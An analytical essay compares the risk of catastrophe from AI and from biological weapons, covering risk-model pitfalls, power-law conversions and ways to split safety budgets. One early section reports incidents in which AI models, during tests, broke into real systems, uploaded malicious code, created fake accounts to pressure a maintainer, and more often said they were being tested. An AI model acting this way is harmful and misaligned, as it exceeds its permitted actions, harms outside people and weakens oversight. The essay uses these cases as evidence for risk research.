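Most current AI risk models make the mistake of assuming that their inputs are independent, and rarely justify it, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at avoiding detection. Checking every pair of inputs soon becomes laborious, because a model with n inputs has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five inputs and 45 for ten.

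The workshop also found that many models are better read as lower bounds, because they cover only the scenarios that somebody chose to include. A lower bound may be enough for comparing two safety measures, but declaring an AI system safe requires an upper bound. Until an AI catastrophe happens, nobody can check a model of one against records, as engineers can with a flood model.

### What near misses can tell

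Records of near misses can partly make up for missing data. Beard, Rowe and Fox give the example of asteroids. If asteroids of a certain size hit Earth with a probability of 0.4% a year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records contains no strike. Close passes are more common. If there were 50 for every strike, astronomers would expect about 20 in the same century and could use them to estimate the annual probability of a strike.

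For AI, several candidates come from the summer of 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

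Nobody can yet use these incidents to estimate the risk from AI the way astronomers use close passes to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers can calculate how many close passes to expect for each strike, but nobody knows how many break-ins to expect for each catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about that ratio. If each break-in had a 50% chance of leading to a catastrophe, there would still be a 6% chance that four in a row did not. It is also unclear how many comparable tests went well, and companies may have had incidents that they did not notice or disclose.

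The cases are much better evidence about a single step. Before 2026, an assessor had to guess whether a model would attack a real system while working on an assigned task. This has now happened at several companies, so in Carpenter and colleagues' terms it has moved from imagined to observed.

Repeating an incident under controlled conditions reveals more than counting incidents. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. An assessor who had attributed the behaviour entirely to the model's belief that it was in a simulation should therefore raise their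 estimate of how likely the behaviour is to recur outside tests. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

### Where investment, secrecy and state action enter

In a model with explicit steps, investment, secrecy and state action each have to change a particular input.

| | Biological weapons | AI |
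|---|---|---|
| Investment | How many people have the skill and equipment, and how well vaccines limit an outbreak | When a dangerous ability first appears, and how much safety research precedes it |
| Secrecy | How many programmes remain hidden, and how likely outsiders are to stop one | How likely a developer's mistake is to come to light before it spreads |
| State action | How many people work in weapons programmes, and how often states go to war | How much access and authority armies give to AI systems, and which systems regulators hold back |

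A risk estimate can depend heavily on a judgement about states. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 18 actual or possible uses of biological weapons by states in 85 years, or about 21% a year, then halved this to 10% because many of the uses took place during great-power wars, which are rare. An assessor who expects such a war soon should not make the same reduction.

A contest between great powers could raise spending, secrecy and military use together, so treating them as three independent inputs would repeat the error in the fault tree above. A safer method is to run the whole model twice, once with an intense contest and once without, and weight the results by how likely each situation is.

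Righetti makes a smaller adjustment of the same kind. People who could do the laboratory work without AI are unusually able, so they are probably also better at the practical side of an attack. Less able people who need AI to complete the laboratory step should have a lower chance of success at the next one. Righetti assumes that this roughly cancels out AI's help with planning, and leaves the chance of success at that step unchanged.

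Readers can often tell from the width of a published range whether the modeller assumed that errors in the inputs were independent. Suppose a model multiplies six inputs, each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some inputs will be too high and others too low, and the result is uncertain by a factor of about 15. If all six tend to be wrong in the same direction, the factor is 3⁶, or 729. A narrow range is therefore a reason to ask how the modeller combined the inputs.

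The easiest way to detect false precision is to change one weakly supported input and recalculate. If a small change in a guess moves the result tenfold, as with the power-law exponent, the second digit of the answer is meaningless. Another test is to split each step in two. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give an overall probability of 11%, and twenty give 1%. Describing the same path in more detail should not lower the answer. If it does, the modeller has probably not raised the probability of each smaller step enough.

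Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions. If the results agree, confidence should rise, and if they disagree, the difference shows which assumption matters most. Averaging can hide that information. For example, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's survey gives a risk of 2.2 in 10,000, while the model of research accidents gives 8 in 10 million and the model of terrorism gives 1.4 in a million. The ordinary average is 74 in a million, almost exactly a third of the survey's figure, because the other two models hardly affect it. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 6 in a million. The choice of average therefore changes the estimate about twelvefold, and readers cannot see this if an assessor publishes only one.

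## A worked comparison of AI and biological weapons

The Forecasting Research Institute's biology panel estimated the risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% with more capable AI. The institute's AI panel considered the death of more than 10% of humanity, so an assessor has to convert the biological figures to that higher threshold before comparing the two risks.

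### One threshold for both surveys

The higher threshold, about 820 million deaths, is 8,200 times the lower one. If deaths follow a power law with exponent α, the annual probability of a catastrophe is

annual probability of an epidemic × 8,200^−α

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* used an exponent, α, of 0.5 for terrorism and 0.41 for war. About one epidemic in 91 would pass the higher threshold with α = 0.5, and about one in 40 with α = 0.41. The table shows the results for both exponents beside the AI panel's medians, counting 2026 as the first year.

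| By the end of | Biology, from 0.3% a year | Biology, from 1.5% a year | AI, slow progress | AI, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02–0.04% | 0.08–0.19% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.08–0.19% | 0.4–0.9% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 0.25–0.56% | 1.2–2.8% | 2% | 10% |

If AI progress is rapid, an AI catastrophe is at least three and a half times as likely as a biological one by every date. If progress is slow, the comparison depends on which biological figure is right. The AI risk is clearly greater than the lower figure but too close to the higher one to rank, and with the higher figure, the biological risk may even be greater by 2030.

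Direct forecasts provide a check on the conversion. Williams reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an engineered-pathogen catastrophe a 0.8% chance by 2100 and biological specialists gave it 3%. Both figures are higher than the range converted from 0.3% a year, even though that range also covers accidents with natural pathogens. The specialists' figure is also slightly above the top of the full converted range.

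### How much depends on the exponent

Neither exponent was estimated from epidemic data, and researchers disagree about which one would fit epidemics. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb analysed 2,500 years of epidemics and concluded that the death tolls are extremely *fat-tailed*, meaning that the rare, largest events account for most of the deaths. They think governments should plan for these extremes and not rely on standard epidemic models, which describe ordinary outbreaks better.

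Corral (2020) reanalysed the same data in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*. For epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, a power law with an exponent of 0.344 fitted well, but so did a log-normal distribution, which does not have a fat tail. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) adds that the best-fitting exponent rises past 1 as the analysis narrows to increasingly large epidemics, which would not normally happen with a true power law whose exponent is below 1.

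| Exponent | Epidemics that pass the threshold | Catastrophe by 2100, from 0.3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.344 | 1 in 22 | 1.0% |
| 0.41 | 1 in 40 | 0.56% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 91 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 1 in 8,200 | 0.003% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 370, so the range of 0.25% to 0.56% makes the conversion look far more precise than it is.

Deliberate epidemics may also differ from natural ones. Righetti notes that forecasters, especially subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were much less likely than the record of natural epidemics implies. One possible reason is that such a virus is very hard to design. This would make the converted figures too high, whereas the direct estimates from 2022 suggest they are too low. Nobody has observed a deliberate epidemic on this scale, so an assessor can't settle this by choosing a better exponent.

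The conversion also holds the annual probability constant for 75 years, although the panel was asked only about 2028. The panel's question included laboratory accidents of every kind, so the result is an estimate for human-caused epidemics, not just those caused by weapons.

### Building the comparison from causes

Surveys don't reveal which facts would change the answer, but a risk model with four factors can:

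annual probability = N × a × r × q

- N is the number of programmes.
- a is the chance that a programme has the dangerous capability.
- r is the chance that a capable programme causes an event in a given year.
- q is the chance that the event passes the catastrophe threshold.

In this comparison, a biological programme is a state weapons programme, and a biological event is an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. An AI programme is a leading developer, and an AI event is an accident or attack that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. The definition of an AI event comes from one of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions.

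Investment mainly affects a, though spending on protection lowers q. Secrecy adds hidden programmes to N and can raise r. Governments change N when they start or close programmes, and they change r when they go to war or hold back. The inputs below are illustrative.

| Input | Biology | AI | What mainly changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 3 | 6 | Secrecy, state action |
| a | 0.3 | 0.5 | Investment |
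| r | 0.01 | 0.01 | Secrecy, state action |
| q | 0.01 | 0.02 | Spending on protection |
| Annual probability | 9 in 100,000 | 6 in 10,000 | |

AI is an estimated 6.7 times as likely as biological weapons to cause a catastrophe in a given year. Over 75 years, the estimated probabilities are 4.4% for AI and 0.7% for biological weapons, both within the ranges from the surveys.

Some of these inputs can be checked against evidence. The US government says two states have offensive biological programmes, so N = 3 allows for one more. According to Cross and Carus, only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have been able to spread biological agents on a large scale. Those two are about 8% of two dozen programmes, so a = 0.3 assumes that today's programmes are more capable than most earlier ones.

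Evidence on r comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which lists the years in which each past programme ran. These total about 277 programme-years, during which biological weapons were used or possibly used 18 times, or about once every 15 programme-years. The deadliest attack the paper records caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, so none of the 18 was an event as defined here. If 30% of those programme-years belonged to capable programmes, the record contains about 83 capable years without an event. At the 95% confidence level, that is compatible with any r up to about 3.5% a year. The assumed 1% is plausible, but the true figure could be several times higher.

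The panel gave a 62% chance of an AI event by 2050 and a 1% to 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by then. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.6% to 8% for AI's q, so q = 0.02 is near the low end. This estimate is rough, because there may be more than one event and the 62% did not assume any particular pace of progress. AI and biology can be compared only on the product of all four factors, not on q alone, because an AI event can be far smaller than a biological one.

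### What would reverse the order

Doubling any one of the four inputs doubles the result, but some inputs can vary much more than others. The table changes only the inputs for biological weapons and keeps AI at 6 in 10,000.

| Change to biology | Annual probability | More likely cause of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 in 10,000 | AI, by 6.7 to 1 |
| Two hidden programmes, N = 5 | 1.5 in 10,000 | AI, by 4 to 1 |
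| Every programme capable, a = 1 | 3 in 10,000 | AI, by 2 to 1 |
| Both of these changes | 5 in 10,000 | AI, by 1.2 to 1 |
| r and q both three times higher | 8.1 in 10,000 | Biology, by 1.35 to 1 |
| r or q ten times higher | 9 in 10,000 | Biology, by 1.5 to 1 |

With the other inputs unchanged, biology would need 17 hidden programmes to be level with AI, and Cross and Carus count no more than ten programmes active at any one time. The chance of being capable can rise only about threefold, because it can't exceed 1, but biology's q could be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.045, depending on which exponent from the literature on epidemics is used.

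Research on r and q is therefore more likely to change the ranking than a better count of programmes. For biology, researchers would need records of laboratory accidents and studies of how well countries contain outbreaks. For AI, they would need to replay incidents under controlled conditions and find out how far a failure in one system can spread before someone stops it. r is easier to study than q because small accidents happen often enough to count. Nobody can observe q at the level of a catastrophe, so researchers can narrow the estimate only by studying the steps that lead to one.

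The number of programmes matters more if a hidden one is more dangerous than average. On Shulman's lowest estimate, 100 people working on a transmissible influenza virus would have about a 5% chance of an escape each year. Suppose one large hidden programme is certain to be capable and has a 10% chance a year of causing an event. With q at 0.01, it would add 10 in 10,000 to the annual risk from biology and put biology ahead of AI. Intelligence agencies would therefore improve the comparison more by ruling out one large programme than by finding two small ones.

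### Risks that change, and failures with a common cause

The four-factor calculation uses the same annual probability for every year, but the AI panel's medians imply that the risk will change over time. If progress is rapid, the implied risk is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. If progress is slow, it is about 0.02% a year until 2030, 0.05% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.02% a year after that. The panel seems to expect the risk to be highest before 2050, but these are medians of separate answers, and nobody was asked to estimate the risk for each year.

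The risk from biology could grow as its tools get cheaper. Suppose its annual probability starts at 9 in 100,000 and grows by 3% a year, while AI's stays at 6 in 10,000 until 2050 and then halves. Biology would overtake AI in about 2067. An assessor who expects the inputs to change should estimate them for several periods and combine the results, because one set of averages would not show the crossover.

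Multiplying by N also assumes that programmes fail independently, which is reasonable for biological programmes that hide from one another. But AI developers use similar methods, train on similar data and hire from the same companies, so one undiscovered flaw could affect all of them. With six developers and a = 0.5, about three are capable. If each has an independent 1% chance of an event each year, the chance of at least one event is about 3% a year. If every event instead comes from a shared flaw with a 1% chance of appearing each year, the chance of any event falls to 1%, but all three systems would fail together.

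Whether that is better or worse depends on q. Separate failures give a catastrophe risk of 3% × 0.02, or 6 in 10,000. A joint failure would carry the same risk if it had a 6% chance of becoming a catastrophe, and more if the chance were higher. It could well be higher, because no developer would have a working system to help contain the failed ones. If the developers share a flaw, adding a seventh who uses the same methods would barely change the risk, which is another reason not to put much weight on the number of developers.

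### When AI helps to make the pathogen

AI also raises the biological risk, so this comparison needs a column for joint risk. Suppose the annual biological risk without AI's help is 0.9 in 10,000, and AI multiplies it by five, as the biology panel's estimates would imply. The biological risk becomes 4.5 in 10,000, of which 3.6 is joint. Suppose also that the 6 in 10,000 for AI already includes those joint events, which leaves 2.4 in 10,000 for AI alone.

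| How the joint events are counted | AI | Biology | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their own column | 2.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Under AI | 6.0 | 0.9 | – |
| Under biology | 2.4 | 4.5 | – |

The total is 6.9 in 10,000 in every row, but the last row reverses the order.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same problem in its experts' reasons. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Those who gave it a smaller share considered the other dangers substantial on their own. Some of this disagreement is about which catastrophes to attribute to AI rather than how likely they are.

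An entry in a 2023 essay contest, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, tried to measure the overlap. It started from forecasts on the website Metaculus of a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% in a five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. Multiplying these gives a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. Dividing that by a 65% chance that someone builds AGI by 2070 gives a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

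The essay then sorts these catastrophes by how intense the competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI shares its developers' goals.

| If AGI arrives by 2070 | Loss of control | Other AI-related routes |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| Catastrophe with no recovery | 5.7% | 6.0% |

The other routes include engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that AI makes more likely or more severe. They are nearly twice as likely as loss of control at the lower threshold but only about as likely at the higher one, because the essay assumes that humanity recovers more often when people still control the AI. The near-tie of 5.7% and 6.0% deserves little weight because it results from dozens of judgements entered as single numbers rather than ranges. The essay also counts mixed cases, such as an uncontrolled AI that helps to start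 a nuclear war, as loss of control, and a different rule would have changed the split.

### A separate row for lone attackers

The biological row covers only states. Lone attackers need their own row because N is far larger for them and r is far smaller. Righetti's model gives a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, or 1.0% with AI help. The results below scale these probabilities to a threshold of 820 million deaths, using exponents of 0.5 and 0.41.

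| Row | Annual probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| State biological programmes | 9 in 100,000 |
| Lone attackers, without AI help | 0.5–1.5 in 100,000 |
| Lone attackers, with AI help | 3.5–10 in 100,000 |
| AI developers | 60 in 100,000 |

If epidemic deaths follow a power law, lone attackers with AI help could be about as dangerous as states. Righetti's range for deaths in an epidemic started by such an attacker is 100,000 to 10 million. If that range describes a log-normal distribution, the epidemic has less than a one in a million chance of killing 820 million people, and the risk from lone attackers falls below 1 in 100 million a year. Both distributions fit the same small epidemics reasonably well, but their probabilities of reaching the catastrophe threshold differ more than a thousandfold.

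The risk also depends on the kind of help that AI gives. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI helps attackers to find more dangerous viruses as well as to make them. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.0% to 1.3%, but the average number of deaths quadruples to 10 million and the top of the range reaches 100 million. This extra ability hardly changes the risk at a threshold of 10,000 deaths, but it could matter more than everything else in the model at a threshold of 10% of humanity, because it raises q. Tests that measure only whether a novice can complete laboratory work would not detect this ability.

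A full comparison would have a separate row for organised groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, which have more money and people than a lone attacker but less time and protection than a state.

### Is biology a fair comparison for AI?

There is a good case that biological risk is a poor analogy for AI. A pathogen has to attack human bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and have been studied intensively. An AI system could do harm through computers, power grids, financial markets or political institutions, few of which have proved robust against such an attack. Countries also have long-established rules for reporting diseases and handling pathogens, whereas for AI it is often unclear what counts as an incident or who should be told. Laboratory workers have a personal reason to follow the rules, since a careless worker may be the first to fall ill, while an AI engineer who skips a test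 runs no such risk.

These differences are a strong reason not to carry numbers from one technology to the other. The example above does so by setting r to 0.01 for both. The history of weapons laboratories provides no evidence for that figure for AI developers, and if AI's true r were below 0.0015, biology would be the greater risk. Researchers estimated the exponents from wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics, so they don't show how an AI failure would grow. The four factors also suit biology better than AI, because they leave out any gradual loss of control, which has no single event to count.

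The objection is much weaker against comparing outcomes. A death counts the same whatever caused it, and a government with one budget has to weigh the two risks even if they have nothing else in common. Even if the analogy fails completely, the comparison can still use a common threshold, annual probabilities and the rule that each event counts once, but the inputs for each row must then come from its own field. The range for AI should probably be wider, because biologists can estimate q from at least some outbreaks, while AI researchers have no comparable events to use.

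## Dividing resources between the risks

Suppose that over some period AI has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and biological weapons have a 1% chance, and a funder has $100 million for prevention. AI is the larger risk, but the next dollar may reduce risk more if spent on biosecurity, either if nobody knows how to make AI safer or if other funders already pay for all the good ideas for doing so. The funder needs to compare *marginal risk reduction*, the fall in risk from the next unit of spending.

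### A rule for splitting the budget

The first million dollars usually does more than the hundredth, because funders start with the best projects. A simple way to describe this is to assume that each 1% increase in spending removes k% of the remaining risk. If k is 0.1, doubling the spending cuts the risk by about 7%. When a risk R already receives x dollars, another 1% costs 0.01x and removes 0.01 × k × R, so

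marginal risk reduction per dollar = k × R ÷ x

If this figure is higher for one risk than for the other, moving a dollar to that risk from the other lowers the total. The total is lowest when the two figures are equal, which happens when spending is proportional to R × k.

| | R × k for AI | R × k for biology | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| k is 0.1 for both | 4% × 0.1 = 0.4% | 1% × 0.1 = 0.1% | 80 to 20 |
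| k is 0.1 for AI and 0.4 for biology | 4% × 0.1 = 0.4% | 1% × 0.4 = 0.4% | 50 to 50 |

Existing spending matters too. If AI already receives $90 million and biology $10 million, the next dollar does more than twice as much for biology as for AI, even if k is the same for both.

R is the risk that remains at the chosen level of spending, so it changes as money moves between the risks. If the 4% and 1% describe a world that spends equally on both, and k is 0.1 for each, the exact best split is 78/22. Moving from an equal split to 80/20 lowers the total risk only from 5% to 4.91%, so small errors in the split add little risk when k is low. The rule also treats every catastrophe past the threshold as equally bad. If one kind would kill twice as many people on average, its R should be doubled.

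Nobody has measured k for either technology. An organiser could ask an expert panel what the risk would be if protective spending doubled. If the panel answered 3.6% instead of 4%, k would be about 0.15. For AI, k might be negative. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* points out that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse one another of increasing it.

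### How this differs from a financial portfolio

A funder should split money between risks because returns diminish. If they did not, the whole budget should go to whichever risk offered the larger reduction per dollar. An investor buys both shares and bonds so that a bad year for one does less damage, and may accept a lower average return in exchange. But a funder trying to prevent catastrophes wants the lowest total risk, and steady returns have no value in themselves. For example, a line of AI safety research with an even chance of a k of 0.2 or zero should get roughly the same amount as a programme with a certain k of 0.1.

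If a war between great powers would raise the risk from both AI and biology, preventing that war is worth more than it would be if it reduced only one of those risks. This also differs from investing, where an investor has reason to hold less of two investments that lose value together.

### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

The R × k rule takes the total budget as given. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that when projects are large compared with the economy, it can be a mistake for a government to set this budget by funding every project whose benefit exceeds its cost.

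In their simplest example, two catastrophes will both happen at a known future date, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Society would give up to 40% to avert one, so each project passes the usual cost-benefit test. Welfare at each date is −1 ÷ consumption, so a loss hurts more when people are already poor.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
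|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting exactly one catastrophe is best. Paying for the first project leaves people with less to live on, so a second sacrifice of 35% would reduce their welfare by more than the second project would save.

Dealing with the most attractive project first can also fail. For any set of averted catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck calculate the score

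(1 + sum of the benefits) ÷ product of (1 + each cost)

where they measure benefits and costs in welfare. Suppose the first of three catastrophes has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and the other two each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Averting only the first scores 1.33, better than averting only one of the others. Averting all three scores 1.37. But averting the second and third and accepting the first scores 1.41, so a government that began with the first would miss the best choice.

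They then apply the method to rough estimates for seven catastrophes, which do not include AI. With moderate aversion to risk, the best policy averts a very deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, and accepts a climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With stronger aversion, it averts the climate catastrophe instead of bioterrorism and storms, even though the probability, severity and cost of bioterrorism have not changed.

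For AI and biology, this problem is small at present. US biodefence spending and the world's AI safety grants together come to about 0.1% of American economic output, so funding one barely reduces the money available for the other. The problem would become important if governments spent several per cent of output on each. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) adds deaths to the model and finds that avoiding major pandemics alone would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

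Their 2015 paper also considers policies that only make a catastrophe less likely. If each further cut in probability costs as much as the last, a government should either completely avert each catastrophe or do nothing about it, with at most one exception that it makes less likely. The R × k rule always gives every risk some money, because it assumes that the first dollar is extremely effective. There is little evidence for either assumption in AI or biology, so an assessor should check whether a recommended split still holds when one assumption is replaced with the other.

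### Extinction compared with smaller attacks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie compared the cost of preventing small and large biological attacks in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They calculated

cost per life-year saved = C ÷ (N × L × R)

where C is the cost, N the expected number of events in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R (here) the share of the risk that the money removes. They assumed that $250 billion would bring health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards for a century. This would cut the harm from ordinary attacks by 20% and the risk of extinction by only 1%, since an attacker aiming at extinction would probably design the disease to defeat medical defences.

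| Event | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Attack that kills 1–10 people | $25 million–$250 million |
| Attack that kills 100–1,000 | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Attack that kills 10,000–100,000 | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, counting future generations | $0.13–$1,600 |
| Extinction, with future benefits discounted by 5% a year | $1,300–$16 million |

Preventing extinction looks extremely cheap per life-year because it would preserve a population of about 10 billion for the next 1.6 million years. Discounting future life-years removes most of that benefit, so prevention meets the usual American health-care benchmark of $100,000 per life-year only under the highest risk estimate, which comes from a conference survey. The discounted range of costs also overlaps with the cost of preventing attacks that kill tens of thousands, so the case for putting extinction first depends heavily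 on how much future people count.

The 1% is a guess, and the calculation gives no comparable figure for AI. The paper's advice to fund more research before committing large sums is easier to accept, because such estimates are unreliable.

### A case that ignores future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and propose a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the measures would lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

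With 5 billion deaths among at most 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives on average. US agencies value safety measures by how much people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If it arrives only after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today, still well above the cost.

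These assumptions are cautious except for the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement. If the reduction were 0.05 points, the benefit would be $323 billion and the measures might not pay for themselves. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic.

A more serious limit is that the study gives only one benefit for the whole package, so it doesn't show how to divide money between AI and biology. Its itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which $300 billion is for biology and at most $10 billion for AI. Yet the risk estimates it uses, from Toby Ord, are 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics over a century. If the AI work and the biological work each supplied half of the 0.1 points, the AI work would return $32 for every dollar and the biological work about $1.08. A package can therefore pass the test even if moving money within it would save many more lives.

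Spending on biological risks has a separate justification, because it could pay for itself by preventing ordinary pandemics, whose frequency is known far better than the risk of a global catastrophe. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the cost of Shulman and Thornley's biological measures.

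### How much to spend on AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with a similar calculation. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. The best level of spending then satisfies

spending ÷ consumption = k × remaining risk × value of life

where value of life is in years of consumption. For two equally deadly risks, the last term is the same, which leaves the R × k rule.

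In the main case, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it, and gives future generations no weight. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year. In the United States, that is about $4.6 trillion, or roughly 2,500 times this year's AI safety grants worldwide.

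Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs. That happens when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. For example, if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1% and the other inputs are unchanged, the best amount is zero. The average is therefore little help in deciding whether a particular safety project is worth funding.

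Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares Jones's value of life with what governments pay to prevent extinction. The United States has spent at most about $3 billion on defence against asteroids since 2015. Chevalier estimates that this lowered the chance of an asteroid killing the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,000 lives on average. That is roughly $750,000 per life, a tenth of the figure Jones's method would use. This suggests that voters and politicians would not accept a budget anywhere near 15.8%, though it does not refute Jones, because governments may be spending too little on asteroids.

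In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the Federal Reserve economist Lashkari questions whether safety spending can be separated from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk also change how companies build AI, or how fast. Their main drawback may be that they delay AI's benefits, a loss that doesn't appear in any safety budget. Lashkari also asks how to decide what to spend when the probability of catastrophe is so uncertain. A government that planned for the worst plausible probability would probably give more to AI risk, because the range of plausible probabilities is wider for AI than for biology.

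### Private money and state programmes

Private investment can raise or lower the value of a safety grant. If faster development raises R, each successful grant prevents more harm. But if new models make safety methods obsolete before anyone can use them, k falls. If R doubles while k halves, the value of the next grant stays the same.

A funder should therefore ask whether developers will adopt the work and whether they would have paid for it anyway. If a company would have covered 60% of a project itself, a $1 million grant adds only $400,000 of research. Influencing what companies do with their own money could achieve more. If the five companies planning up to $828 billion of capital spending this year had to spend an amount equal to 1% of that on safety, they would provide about $8 billion, more than four times the total of all AI safety grants.

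A foundation can't buy out a government's weapons programme, so it has to fund agreements and inspections instead. In 2017 the Biological Weapons Convention had a support staff of three and cost less than $1 million a year to run, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of $77 million and more than 450 posts. Shulman and Thornley would raise the biological budget to $80 million a year, which is only a quarter of 1% of the total spending they itemise. They also want inspectors to have the power to investigate suspected violations. Without that power, extra staff might do little, since the Soviet Union ran its largest biological weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty.

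Treaties matter for AI for a different reason. Chevalier warns that if rich countries pay for safety research, others can benefit without contributing. If the United States instead slows its own development, countries that badly need the economic gains may speed theirs up. Sharing costs would help with the first problem. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, a $1 trillion project that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries. Solving the second problem requires limits that every major developer accepts and others can check.

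### When to pay for information

Secrecy makes it valuable to investigate before spending the main budget. Suppose a funder must choose between two programmes that cost $100 million each. The biological programme would certainly lower the risk by 2 in a million. The AI programme has an even chance of lowering it by 6 in a million or not at all, depending on facts that a developer keeps secret.

Without more information, AI is the better choice, with an average reduction of 3 in a million. If an evaluation could reveal the facts first, the funder would choose AI when it works and biology when it does not, for an average of

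0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 in a million

If the benefits shrink in proportion to the money left over, the funder should be willing to pay up to $25 million for the evaluation. Paying that much would leave three-quarters of the budget and reduce the expected benefit from 4 to 3, the same as without the evaluation. If the AI programme had a 95% chance of working, the evaluation would be worth less than $2 million, because it would be less likely to change the decision.

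For biological weapons, this favours intelligence and inspections that could rule out a large hidden programme. For AI, it favours evaluators who can see unreleased models and publish what they find. Governments and companies may also behave better if they expect an inspection, a benefit that the calculation leaves out. But waiting for information leaves people exposed, so a funder shouldn't delay measures that are worthwhile whatever the information turns out to be.

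### Measures that reduce both risks

In the earlier worked comparison, the annual risk was 2.4 in 10,000 from AI alone, 0.9 from biology alone and 3.6 from pathogens made with AI's help. Halving the risk from AI-assisted pathogens would remove 1.8 in 10,000, compared with 1.2 for halving the risk from AI alone and 0.45 for biology alone.

Several measures address the risk of attackers using AI to make pathogens. AI companies can stop their models from helping attackers, and sellers of synthetic DNA can screen orders. Shulman and Thornley also propose a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would search waste water for unusual genetic material. It would cost about $18 billion to set up in the United States and $10 billion a year to run. The network could detect a new pathogen whether or not AI had helped to make it, but it would not protect against an AI system that escaped control through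 computer networks.

Separate budgets for each risk can lead to poor decisions about such measures. An AI fund and a biology fund may each leave DNA screening to the other, or both may claim its whole benefit. Jones's paper shows how easily this could happen. One of its examples of AI risk is a virus invented with AI, so some spending on vaccines could count as protection from AI.

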